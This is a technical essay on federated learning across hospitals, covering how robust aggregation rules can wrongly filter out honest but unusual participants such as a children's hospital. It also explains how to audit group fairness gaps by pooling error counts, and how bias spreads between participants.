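Suppose five general hospitals and one children's hospital train a model that flags chest X-rays for possible tumours. One of its parameters is the weight on a wide shadow in the upper middle of the chest. That shadow can be a tumour in an adult, but in a baby it is usually the thymus, an immune organ that shrinks with age. Training raises the weight by 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 at the general hospitals but lowers it by 0.6 at the children's hospital, because most of the wide shadows in the children's hospital's archive are harmless.

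An attacker who wanted the model to miss tumours in adults could also send −0.6, so the coordinator can't tell from the number whether the hospital's patients are unusual or its staff are dishonest. A rare-disease centre has the same problem because it trains the model on signs that other hospitals almost never see.

The median of the six updates is 0.20, the same value the general hospitals would get without the children's hospital, and a model trained this way will raise more false alarms about healthy babies. The plain average, 0.07, takes the babies into account, but averaging would give an attacker the same influence as the children's hospital. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the same dilemma. The coordinator should ignore a strange update from a malicious participant, but the same update from an honest one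 is a valuable source of specialised data.

### The same update can be right or wrong

In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda (2025) built a very small example in which six participants train a model on two yes-or-no inputs. The correct answer is yes if at least one input is yes. In a clinic, the inputs might be two symptoms, either of which calls for treatment. Only the sixth participant has cases in which one particular symptom occurs alone.

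No participant in this example is malicious, but the coordinator guards against one bad participant, as it might in practice. Krum and the trimmed mean both discard the sixth participant's contribution. The model's accuracy falls from 100% to 50% on the sixth participant's data and stays at 100% on the other five's. Overall accuracy is still 92%.

Now suppose that the symptom that only the sixth participant sees on its own is harmless, and the correct answer depends only on the other symptom. The first five participants' data fit this rule just as well, so their updates would not change. The sixth participant's update would not change either, but it would now teach the model something false. No detector that looks only at updates can accept the sixth participant in the first case and reject it in the second.

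Even with the records, an auditor might not be able to tell an honest hospital from an attacker. Rance and Svoboda cite earlier work in which attackers produced harmful updates from clean data just by changing the order in which the training program read it.

### How much disagreement a federation can tolerate

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how far this problem limits any possible method. They measure how much honest hospitals disagree by comparing their gradients. Hospital $k$'s gradient, $\nabla F_k(w)$, lists how steeply its average error $F_k$ rises with each parameter of the model $w$, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let $H$ be the set of honest hospitals and $\nabla F_H(w)$ their average gradient. The constants $G$ and $B$ limit the disagreement if, for every model $w$,

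$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k \in H} \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F_H(w) \rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2\, \lVert \nabla F_H(w) \rVert^2$$

$G$ covers the disagreement that remains at the best model for the honest hospitals as a group, where the average gradient is zero. In the X-ray example, the children's hospital's update would still lower the weight on the shadow, and the general hospitals' updates would raise it. $B$ covers the extra disagreement when the model is away from that point. For example, if half the hospitals have a gradient of 2 and the other half 0, the average is 1 and the average squared distance from it is also 1. If $G = 0$, $B^2$ must then be at least 1.

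Earlier theory mostly used $G$ alone. Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even for least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a straight line, because the disagreement can grow without limit as the model gets worse.

With $f$ bad hospitals out of $n$, no method can guarantee a useful model unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

The fraction on the right is the breakdown point. It is one half when $B = 0$ and falls as honest hospitals disagree more. Below the breakdown point, some error is still unavoidable in the worst case:

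$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{G^2}{8\mu} \times \frac{f}{n - 2f - B^2 f}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the final model's error on the honest hospitals' patients minus the lowest error any model could achieve. The constant $\mu$ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model. The table gives the minimum $\varepsilon$ in multiples of $G^2/8\mu$.

| $B^2$ | One bad hospital in four | One bad in six | Two bad in six |
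|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | No guarantee |
| 2 | No guarantee | 0.50 | No guarantee |
| 3 | No guarantee | 1.00 | No guarantee |

A federation of four can therefore withstand one bad hospital only if $B^2$ is below 2, and a federation of six only if it is below 4. These are worst-case limits, so a particular federation may do better. The coordinator also can't calculate $G$ and $B$ exactly, because it would need to know which hospitals are honest.

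The proof compares two situations that look identical to the coordinator. Suppose the best value of a parameter is 1 for hospital 1 and 0 for hospital 4. The best value is also 0 for hospitals 2 and 3, but the parameter matters only a tenth as much to them. If hospital 4 is the attacker, the best value for the other three combined is 0.83. If hospital 1 is the attacker, it is 0. The coordinator receives the same updates either way, so any value it picks is at least 0.42 from the right answer in one of the two situations. The result depends on $B$ because $B$ limits how little the parameter can matter to hospitals 2 and 3.

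Allouah and colleagues also tested the limit on handwritten digits, giving each of ten honest participants images of only one digit. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median all failed once more than a quarter of the participants were bad, even with the mixing step from *Fixing by Mixing*. Real hospitals' data rarely differ that sharply.

Existing rules may not reach the theoretical limit. Allouah and colleagues' guarantee requires $\kappa B^2 < 1$, where $\kappa$ is the rule's worst-case squared error relative to the disagreement among honest updates. With one bad hospital in six, the lowest possible $\kappa$ is 0.25, which again gives $B^2 < 4$. Multi-Krum's $\kappa$ is at least 1 in such a federation, so the guarantee holds only if $B^2$ is below 1. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues,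 2026) proposes a newer rule whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible, but no rule can eliminate that minimum error.

The coordinator can instead try to reduce the disagreement by using a larger model. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the minimum error disappears if a single model can fit every honest hospital's data, provided $B$ is small enough. For instance, a model that recognises a baby's chest could ignore the wide shadow there and still flag it in adults. The coordinator can also shorten local training, since honest updates drift further apart with every local step (Allouah, Voitovych and Guerraoui, 2024), but the hospitals would then need more rounds.

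### Why bucketing needs more hospitals

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. In each round, the coordinator shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Averaging reduces the variance between the rule's inputs by a factor of $s$. But one bad update corrupts its bucket's average, so the share of bad inputs can rise by up to the same factor.

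They tested buckets of two on handwritten digits, with different participants holding different digits. In the first test, some digits were much rarer than others and all 20 participants were honest. In the second, five of 25 participants were malicious and copied one honest participant's update exactly. The copies make that participant's data count six times, and no filter can tell them from the original. The table shows the accuracy in percent.

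| Rule | All honest | All honest, with buckets | Copying attack | Copying attack, with buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Buckets helped the median and geometric median most, while centred clipping worked almost as well without them. Against the copying attack, a plain average did better than any robust rule, because each copy had only the weight of one ordinary hospital's update.

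Bucketing works only if most buckets contain no bad update, which requires $n/s > 2f$, where $n$ is the number of hospitals, $s$ is the bucket size and $f$ is the number of bad hospitals. With buckets of two, a federation needs at least five hospitals to withstand one bad hospital and nine to withstand two. Krum needs at least five buckets, and so nine hospitals, to withstand even one bad hospital. The federations in the FLamby collection have only two to six members.

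Six hospitals make enough buckets of two for the median, but this bucketing would not help the children's hospital. Its bucket, shared with a general hospital, would average between −0.25 and −0.15, while the other two would average between 0.15 and 0.25. The median of the three would be 0.15 or 0.20, so the coordinator would still ignore the children's hospital's bucket in every round. Buckets of three wouldn't help either, because there would be only two of them, and the median of two buckets is just their average, which gives no protection against an attacker.

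### Who gets filtered out

The evidence that filtering harms minority patients comes mostly from settings other than hospitals. According to Malkani, Touat and Bouchenak observed in 2023 that robust aggregation treated demographic groups unequally on tabular data. In Malkani's own tests on clinical data, robust rules usually discounted the hospital with the most unusual updates, regardless of the hospital's size.

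Rance and Svoboda found a much smaller effect on census records than in their six-participant example. The accuracy gap between common and uncommon records grew by 0.5 percentage points with Krum and 2.0 with the trimmed mean. But the ten participants in the census test held random shares of the same data, so none of them was as unusual as a children's hospital.

The conflict is sharper if the coordinator also tries to help badly served hospitals. In q-fair federated learning, each hospital multiplies its update by its current error raised to a power $q$:

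$$u_k = F_k(w)^q\, \Delta_k$$

With $q = 1$, a hospital whose error is 0.9 multiplies its update by a factor three times as large as a hospital whose error is 0.3. A filter that rejects large updates will therefore tend to reject the hospitals that the method is supposed to help. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on three image collections and one collection of news articles, with ten honest participants and four attackers in each round. It counted rejections among the fifth of honest updates with the highest error. The ranges in the table cover the four collections.

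| Filter | High-error honest updates rejected (%) | The same, under the worst attack (%) | Bad updates rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs, based on size | 22–36 | 70–92 | 61–69 |
| BOBA, based on class mixtures | 0–6 | 0–22 | 14–37 |
| FUSE | 0–10 | 0–68 | 86–100 |

FUSE requires the coordinator to hold 20 labelled examples of each class. It uses these examples to compute the update that each class would produce by itself, then checks whether a participant's update could be a mixture of those single-class updates. A participant with many cases of a rare class can pass this test even if its update is large. An update scores badly if it subtracts a class or if no mixture could produce it.

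FUSE's guarantees assume that each class looks the same at every hospital and only the proportions differ. A children's hospital violates this assumption because a healthy baby's chest doesn't look like a healthy adult's. FUSE is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows how it works. On one image collection, an attacker who stayed within the plausible mixtures reduced accuracy from 82.4% to 65.6%.

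Sun and colleagues also tested what happens when the coordinator expects too many attackers. It always prepared to reject four updates, while the true number of attackers fell from four to zero. The share of the honest participants' fairness weighting that survived the filter fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case, but accuracy hardly changed, so a coordinator that watched only accuracy would not notice the loss.

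Removing the filters would expose patients to a different kind of unfairness. Rance and Svoboda simulated an attacker who tried to make the census model less accurate for women. The attack widened the accuracy gap by 53 percentage points when there was no defence, but changed it by less than two when Krum or the trimmed mean was used. A more careful attacker might still get past these filters. *Fairis* (2026) describes attacks that keep the model's overall accuracy close to normal, so the malicious update stays within the usual range of honest ones. A distance filter could then accept that update and still reject the honest one from the children's hospital.

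Rance and Svoboda also tried rejecting any update that made the model less fair. On a collection of everyday photographs, this rule reduced the attack's effect on the accuracy gap from 85 percentage points to 0.3. But in another example with six participants, the rule rejected an honest participant with rare data, and accuracy on that participant's data fell from 100% to 75%. New kinds of data can make a model less fair for a few rounds before they make it fairer.

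### What the remedies cost in security

Xu and Leung (2026), in *Fed-Equilibrium Framework for Topological Pareto Control*, filter updates by direction, then give the minority hospitals extra weight. In their simulation, ten Canadian sites with 37,287 synthetic records and three American sites with 974 trained a small language model together. The error on the American records was 0.340, compared with 0.857 under FedAvg, while the error on the Canadian records was about 0.98 with both methods.

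The experiment didn't test the filter, because every site was honest and the updates were almost perfectly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99. The extra weight given to the American sites would also help an attacker. Weighting by patient numbers gives them about 0.03 times the Canadian sites' weight, and Xu and Leung raised this to 2.0 times. If 2.0 is the ratio of the two groups' total weights, the three small American sites control two-thirds of the average, and a malicious one could do far more damage than under FedAvg.

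Another approach is to group similar hospitals and look for outliers within each group. *EBS-CFL* (2025) combines grouping with encryption and reports better protection on heterogeneous data than FLTrust. In a small federation, however, the groups may be too small for useful comparison. The children's hospital would be alone in its group. If there were two children's hospitals and their updates conflicted, the coordinator couldn't tell which was at fault. An attacker could also imitate the hospitals in a smaller group to gain more influence there. It's safer to group hospitals by facts the coordinator can confirm elsewhere, such as their licences or published patient numbers, than by their updates.

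Personalised models such as FedPer, where each hospital keeps its own final layers, reduce the need for hospitals to agree. The children's hospital could then interpret the wide shadow differently without changing the result for adults. The coordinator never sees the private layers, so each hospital has to check its own. A hospital that adopts the model later must train its own private layers before using it.

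Hospitals can also choose how much to rely on the shared model. *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients* (2024) shows that they should rely on it less when there are more attackers or when honest participants disagree more. If the task is simple enough, training alone is often better. But Malkani found that some hospitals would have a much less accurate model for their own patients if they left the federation.

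Comparing each hospital's updates with its own past updates protects a hospital that is always unusual. The children's hospital would send an update near −0.6 in the first round and similar ones afterwards, so the coordinator would have no reason to flag it later. Krum instead compares participants with one another. When Rance and Svoboda used it, it ranked some honest participants as less trustworthy round after round, even though the data had been divided at random. But comparison with past updates may miss an attacker who is malicious from the first round, because that attacker's updates are consistent, or one who changes slowly. It would also probably flag an honest hospital that opens a neonatal ward.

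The coordinator can also ask the hospital for an explanation before excluding it. The explanation adds information from outside the updates, so Rance and Svoboda's impossibility argument no longer applies. Asking is practical in a federation of a few named hospitals, and it is worth doing because most alarms will be false if bad updates are rare. The children's hospital could answer with the age distribution of its patients, and a radiologist there could review some of the films with wide shadows.

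If the person who sent the update also explains why it is unusual, an attacker can claim to have unusual patients. The coordinator should therefore ask someone who doesn't run the training, and compare the answer with what it already knows about the hospital.

The coordinator must also decide what to do with the hospital's updates while it waits for a reply. Accepting them in full gives an attacker several more rounds, while leaving them out means an honest hospital's patients go unrepresented in those rounds. Centred clipping is a reasonable compromise, because it limits the hospital's influence without removing it. The coordinator still has to set a deadline, since even small effects on the model can add up if the hospital takes twenty rounds to reply.

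## Measuring bias without access to patient records

A model built from ordinary updates can still miss more cases in one group of patients than in another. The coordinator can measure this gap without seeing any records, because it is the difference between two error rates, which can be calculated from counts. Each hospital runs the model on its own patients, counts the mistakes in each group, and sends the coordinator only the counts.

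### Missed cases, false alarms and wrong risks

Suppose a model flags chest X-rays that may show a disease. For each group $g$, a hospital counts the sick patients the model flags ($TP_g$) and misses ($FN_g$), and the healthy patients it flags ($FP_g$) and clears ($TN_g$). This gives two rates:

$$\text{sensitivity}_g = \frac{TP_g}{TP_g + FN_g}, \qquad \text{false-positive rate}_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g + TN_g}$$

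The group gap in sensitivity is the sensitivity in group X minus the sensitivity in group Y, and the gap in false-positive rate is calculated the same way. A model with no gap in sensitivity satisfies "equal opportunity", and one with no gap in either rate satisfies "equalised odds". *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats the choice between such measures as a policy decision, because the errors have different consequences. *From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* points out that a missed case can delay treatment, while a false alarm can cause anxiety and unnecessary tests.

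Many clinical models predict each patient's risk of an outcome, such as death, instead of a yes or no. Such a model is well calibrated if about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. If 20% of those patients in group X die but 30% of those in group Y do, the model underestimates the risk for group Y.

Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026), in *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, showed that a model can look good on other measures and still be badly calibrated. They simulated a federation with the records of 49 American hospitals and trained models to predict death in hospital. Only 10% of the patients died, so the training program gave deaths extra weight, which made the models overstate everyone's risk. The average difference between predicted and actual risk was 27 percentage points. A simple correction on separate data reduced it to 0.6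 points and left the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. None of the nine earlier federated studies in their comparison had reported calibration. A correction fitted to all patients can still leave the predicted risks too high for one group and too low for another, so the coordinator needs to measure calibration by group.

No model can satisfy every measure if the groups have different rates of disease. Suppose the sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 10% in both groups, but 30% of group X is sick and only 10% of group Y. The gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rate are both zero, yet 77% of the flagged patients in group X are sick, compared with 47% in group Y.

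Another common measure, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of each group. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) uses it to assess models that predict deaths in intensive care, and reports that its system reduced the difference between groups from 23.1 to 3.1 percentage points. A smaller difference isn't necessarily better for patients, because if one group is older and dies more often, an accurate model should flag a larger share of it.

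### Why the coordinator has to send the model out

The coordinator can't work out a gap between patient groups from the updates, because each update averages the effects of all the hospital's patients. For example, a hospital might have equal numbers of patients in groups X and Y. If group X's data raises a parameter by 0.3 and group Y's lowers it by 0.1, the hospital sends an update of 0.1. A hospital where both groups' data raises the parameter by 0.1 sends the same update.

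Even the finished parameters aren't enough to measure the gap, because it also depends on who the patients are. For example, the model that relies on chest drains has an age gap only where young adults arrive without a drain more often than older patients do, and the coordinator doesn't know those rates.

An audit without access to patient records sends the model to the data. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (2025) describes how the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge sent programs that outline brain tumours to 32 institutions in several countries and evaluated them on the data held there. The programs generalised well on average, but the worst cases exposed failures specific to certain data. An audit that compares patient groups works in the same way and needs five steps.

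1. Before anyone runs the model, the coordinator fixes the definitions: what counts as the disease, how to assign patients to groups, which dates to include, what risk triggers a flag, and how to count a patient with several scans.
2. It sends every hospital the same version of the model.
3. Each hospital runs the model on patients it did not use for training and fills in the four counts for each group.
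4. The hospitals combine their counts in a secure sum, a cryptographic method that gives the coordinator the totals but no single hospital's counts.
5. The coordinator calculates the pooled rates and gaps, with a confidence interval for each.

For two groups, each hospital contributes eight numbers. Ali and colleagues collect only four, the counts of flagged and unflagged patients in each group, which are enough to measure demographic parity but don't show how many of them were sick. To check calibration, the hospitals also sort patients into agreed bands of predicted risk and report, for each band, the number of patients, the sum of their predicted risks and the number of deaths.

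If every hospital counts correctly, the totals are exactly what the coordinator would get from one pooled database. The AUC is harder to combine because it compares pairs of patients, who may be in different hospitals. More complicated analyses can still come very close to the pooled result. *Concordance and validity of federated versus centralized analyses in treatment-resistant depression* compared the two approaches for a standard risk model and found closely matching calibration and subgroup results.

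### When local and pooled gaps disagree

Suppose two hospitals test a model on 220 patients who have the disease.

| | Group X detected | Group Y detected | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | +10 |
| Hospital B | 5 of 10 (50%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | −10 |
| Both together | 95 of 110 (86%) | 68 of 110 (62%) | +25 |

The local gaps average zero, but across the federation the model misses 38% of the sick patients in group Y and 14% of those in group X. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled gap is about 13 to 35 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

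The pooled gap arises because the model works much worse at hospital B, where most of group Y goes for treatment. Averaged over the two groups, it detects 85% of cases at A and 55% at B. If it detected cases in both groups at each hospital's average rate, the pooled gap would still be 24.5 points.

A hospital can use the local gap to see whether the model treats its own patients unequally. The coordinator can use the pooled gap to see whether the model is more likely to miss sick patients in one group across the federation, whatever the reason. According to *Achieving Fairness Across Local and Global Models in Federated Learning* (2024), the pooled gap also indicates how the model will perform for a new participant, but this holds only if the new hospital resembles the federation as a whole. For a hospital much like B, B's results are a better guide.

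The average of the local gaps is the least useful figure, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. The largest local gap in either direction, reported with each hospital's overall sensitivity, would be more useful. Here the coordinator would see that sensitivity is low at hospital B, where an old scanner or a different mix of disease might explain the missed cases. Retraining the model to treat X and Y equally within each hospital would not fix the main problem, which is hospital B's low sensitivity.

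Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, worked out when the two kinds of gap must disagree. They measure unfairness by how much a model's decision $\hat{Y}$ reveals about a person's group $Z$. The global version is the mutual information $I(Z;\hat{Y})$, which is zero when the decision reveals nothing about the group. The local version, $I(Z;\hat{Y}\mid S)$, measures the same thing when the institution $S$ is already known. Each splits into two parts:

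$$I(Z;\hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}, \qquad I(Z;\hat{Y}\mid S) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

Unique disparity appears in both measures, while redundant disparity appears only in the pooled data. In one of the paper's examples, two banks share a model that approves every customer of the first bank and rejects every customer of the second. Men make up 90% of the first bank's customers and 10% of the second's. Neither bank treats its male and female customers differently, but overall the model approves 90% of men and 10% of women.

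Masked disparity is visible only in local results. Suppose two banks have the same number of male customers and the same number of female customers, and the model approves only men at one bank and only women at the other. The pooled approval rates for men and women are then identical. A coordinator that saw only a secure sum would find no gap, although every customer's result depended on their sex. Hospitals therefore need to calculate their local gaps too, and at least tell the coordinator when one exceeds an agreed limit.

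### Small groups, missing labels and biased diagnoses

Hospital A detected 8 of its 10 cases in group Y. A Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, shows how little that result proves. For an observed rate $\hat{p}$ among $n$ patients, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, and the gap at hospital A anywhere from −6 to +41 points. To pin down a sensitivity of 80% to within five points either way, a hospital needs about 250 sick patients from the group. If one person in 20 has the disease, that means testing about 5,000 members of the group. Twenty-five hospitals with ten cases each could reach 250 together, but none of them would know much about its own gap.

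Privacy rules can distort the figures further. Many institutions don't release small counts, because someone might recognise a patient from them. If hospitals A and B each withheld every count below 10, the coordinator would lose group Y at A and group X at B. It would then compare group X's 90% at A with group Y's 60% at B and report a gap of 30 points instead of 25. A secure sum avoids this, since none of the totals is small, but the coordinator then can't see the gap at each hospital.

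Ali and colleagues protect patients by adding random noise to each count before encrypting it. At their privacy setting, the noise on a single count would typically be about three patients, so hospital A's 8 detections could easily become 5 or 11. The noise matters less in a large federation. If 20 hospitals each detected 8 of 10 cases, the total of 160 would typically be off by about 13.

Checks on the groups that are easiest to measure can also miss errors in smaller groups within them. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) examines whether this happens when ethnicity, gender or insurance is checked alone. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases among women with private insurance and men with public insurance, but 60% among women with public insurance and men with private insurance. If the four groups have the same number of cases, the sensitivity is 75% for each sex and for each type of insurance,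 so neither check shows a gap. Checking combinations of categories would reveal the difference, but each extra category divides the patients into smaller groups, which widens the confidence intervals.

Hospitals also have to know which group a patient belongs to. *FairFedMed* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of eye scans from 16,681 patients in Massachusetts, assembled for research on gaps between groups. Of these patients, 1.6% preferred Spanish and 1.9% had no recorded language. The records listed 3.7% as Hispanic and gave no ethnicity for another 3.5%. If most of those unlabelled patients were Hispanic, the true group would be almost twice as large, and its error rate could be quite different. Hospitals may also define groups differently, for instance if one asks patients their race and another lets a clerk choose.

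The diagnoses are a deeper problem because the audit uses them to decide which predictions are right. *Beyond Demographic Balance* notes that health records reflect differences in access to care, measurement and coding as well as in disease. Suppose each group has 100 people with a disease, but doctors have diagnosed 90 of them in group X and only 60 in group Y. If the model finds 90% of the diagnosed cases in each group, the audit shows no gap. But if the model has also learned to miss the people whom doctors miss, it finds 81 of the 100 sick people in group X and 54 of the 100 in group Y, a true gap of 27 percentage points.

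Collecting more counts would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap. It is better to use an outcome that doesn't depend on a doctor's suspicion. Li and colleagues defined glaucoma by the result of a visual-field test instead of a recorded diagnosis. This removes one source of bias, but patients who never got the test are still missing.

### Group gaps in recent clinical studies

Reviews give conflicting impressions of how often researchers check for gaps between patient groups. *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* reports that 32 of its 38 studies addressed fairness explicitly, but it counted any substantive discussion of equity, and half of the 38 dealt with fairness between institutions rather than between patient groups. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* cites an audit of 20 studies in which fewer than a quarter reported any fairness measure. *Federated learning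 for cardiovascular disease prediction* reports that formal fairness assessment is uncommon in its field and that federation itself limits central auditing.

Li and colleagues provide the most detailed recent measurements. They divided the Massachusetts eye patients among three simulated sites and trained models to detect glaucoma. They also used 10,000 chest X-rays from a Californian collection and 10,000 from a Boston collection, treating each collection as a separate site. One team held all the data, so this was a simulation, but the differences between the chest X-ray sites were real.

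Two of the methods in the comparison start from CLIP, a general-purpose image and text model. PromptFL leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only the text descriptions that it matches to each image. FairLoRA, the team's own method, adds small trainable layers to the part of CLIP that processes images, with some separate parameters for each group. The table shows results separately for Asian, Black and White patients.

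| Site | Method | AUC, all patients (%) | Gap in sensitivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | PromptFL | 78.7 | 21.1 |
| Chest X-rays, Boston | FairLoRA | 84.2 | 6.4 |
| Eye photographs, site 2 | PromptFL | 72.6 | 15.0 |
| Eye photographs, site 2 | FairLoRA | 80.2 | 19.8 |
| Eye photographs, site 3 | PromptFL | 74.7 | 9.7 |
| Eye photographs, site 3 | FairLoRA | 78.7 | 28.0 |

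On the Boston X-rays, FairLoRA performed better for every group. The AUC rose from 70.9% to 82.3% for Black patients and from 81.7% to 85.6% for White patients. On eye photographs, it raised overall accuracy but widened the gap in sensitivity, which nearly tripled at site 3. The AUC for Black patients at that site was 71.0% with FairLoRA and 73.2% with PromptFL, a difference that could be due to chance.

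Li and colleagues describe FairLoRA's gaps on eye photographs as slightly higher than those of methods like PromptFL but still competitive. They prefer a measure that lowers the overall AUC when the groups' AUCs differ, and FairLoRA does well on it in most comparisons. But a clinic that used the model at a fixed threshold to flag patients would have to deal with the gap in sensitivity.

The results by language are too uncertain to use. About 270 of the 16,681 patients preferred Spanish. A fifth of patients were set aside for testing across three sites, so each site would have had around 18 Spanish speakers in its test set, about half with glaucoma. On 3D eye scans, three methods had an AUC of exactly 87.5% for Spanish speakers at one site, probably because AUC can take only a few values with so few patients.

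In *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, Ren, Park and colleagues (2025) trained models on 108,486 operations at two Florida hospitals and planned separate tests by sex, race, age and type of surgery. For race, they compared African American patients with everyone else, grouping White, Asian and Native American patients together. They used the AUC and a similar score, neither of which measures how many cases a model misses at a given threshold.

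Their data could easily produce a gap like the one in the two-hospital example. African Americans made up 14% of the training patients in Gainesville and 35% in Jacksonville. Jacksonville treated nearly half of the African American patients but only 22% of the others. The federated model predicted wound complications less well there, with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.80 in Gainesville. Even if the model worked equally well for both racial groups within each hospital, African American patients would get worse predictions on average.

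Privacy protection can also affect the results. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss* tested federated models that outline bones on X-rays and found that new training methods reduced differences between demographic groups. Versions with noise added to protect privacy performed worse.

### How one hospital's bias spreads

A hospital can receive a more biased model from the federation than it would have trained alone. *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* (Chang and Shokri, 2023) showed this with US census data divided by place among 51 participants, each with 1,000 training records. The models predicted income, employment or public health insurance. Chang and Shokri also tested a model that predicts age from celebrity photographs, which they divided at random. On each participant's own data, they measured the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive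 rate and took the larger. The table shows the average gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task and groups | Trained alone | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
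| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from photographs, by sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

Federated training widened the gap in three of the seven cases and narrowed it in four. On income, it raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.5% but also widened the sex gap by a third, so a participant that looked only at accuracy would have missed the wider gap.

Participants with large gaps of their own generally benefited from joining, and those with small gaps lost out. Some of this is automatic, because everyone receives the same model. The more direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Chang and Shokri removed one participant's update from each round's average and measured how the gap changed for the others. Adding the changes over all the rounds gives participant $i$'s influence on participant $j$:

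$$I_{i,j} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Delta(w_{t,-i}, D_j) - \Delta(w_t, D_j)\big]$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, $w_{t,-i}$ is the same model without $i$'s update, and $\Delta(w, D_j)$ is the gap on $j$'s data. A negative value means $i$ made the gap at $j$ worse. Participants whose own models were most biased tended to have the most negative influence, and the harm built up throughout training.

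In the income model, much of the sex gap depended on 104 of the 1,792 parameters, which connect the "sex" input to the rest of the network. Biased participants made these parameters larger, and averaging spread the increase to every participant's model. When Chang and Shokri multiplied the 104 parameters by 0.1, the gap shrank from 0.198 to 0.05 and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Multiplying them by 10 instead increased the gap to 0.96.

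A coordinator whose model uses sex or race as an input could therefore watch the corresponding parameters for growth. This would take little computation, but it doesn't work for most medical imaging models, which have no such input. Leaving sex and race out of a model doesn't prevent bias either, because the model can infer them from other information, such as a postcode. Sex is also sometimes medically relevant, so shrinking its parameters could make the predictions worse for both sexes.

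These participants spread bias unintentionally, but an attacker can do it on purpose. *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) describes an early attack of this kind, which widened the gaps between demographic groups while keeping the model reasonably accurate. It worked on three datasets, even against defences that included training methods designed for fairness. *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single malicious participant could increase bias by up to 90% while maintaining overall accuracy. If that is a relative increase, a gap of 10 points would grow to 19.

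Neither experiment involved a working clinical federation, but Kasyap and colleagues' attack succeeded against several robust aggregation rules, so robust aggregation isn't a reliable substitute for measuring the gap. Counting the model's errors by group would expose the damage if the hospitals report honest counts.

### Changing the weights to reduce a gap

Once the coordinator has found a gap, it can give some hospitals more weight in training. Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri and colleagues proposed in 2019, trains the model for the worst possible mixture of hospitals:

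$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k F_k(w), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k = 1$$

As before, $F_k(w)$ is the model's average error at hospital $k$, and $\lambda_k$ is that hospital's weight. The worst mixture puts all the weight on the hospital with the highest error, so in practice the coordinator raises that hospital's weight a little each round until another hospital has the highest error.

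In the two-hospital example, this would shift weight to B and probably help group Y, since most of its patients go there. It would do little for a group that makes up 5% of the patients at every hospital, because that group would count for 5% however the hospitals were weighted. Chang and Shokri therefore list it as a method for addressing differences between participants, not between demographic groups. A variant could weight patient groups instead, but each hospital would then have to report its error for every group.

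The method also increases the influence of bad data. If B's error is high because a script has scrambled its labels, the coordinator gives the scrambled labels more and more weight. A dishonest hospital could gain the same influence by exaggerating its error. The coordinator might try to prevent this with an outlier filter, but such filters tend to reject the hospitals that the method is supposed to help.

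*FairFed* (2021) uses the group gap itself to set the weights. Each hospital reports its local gap $G_k$ and its contribution to the pooled gap $G$. As *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) gives the formula, the coordinator then reduces the weight of hospitals whose local gap differs from the pooled one:

$$\text{weight}_k \propto \frac{n_k}{n}\, e^{-\beta\, |G - G_k|}$$

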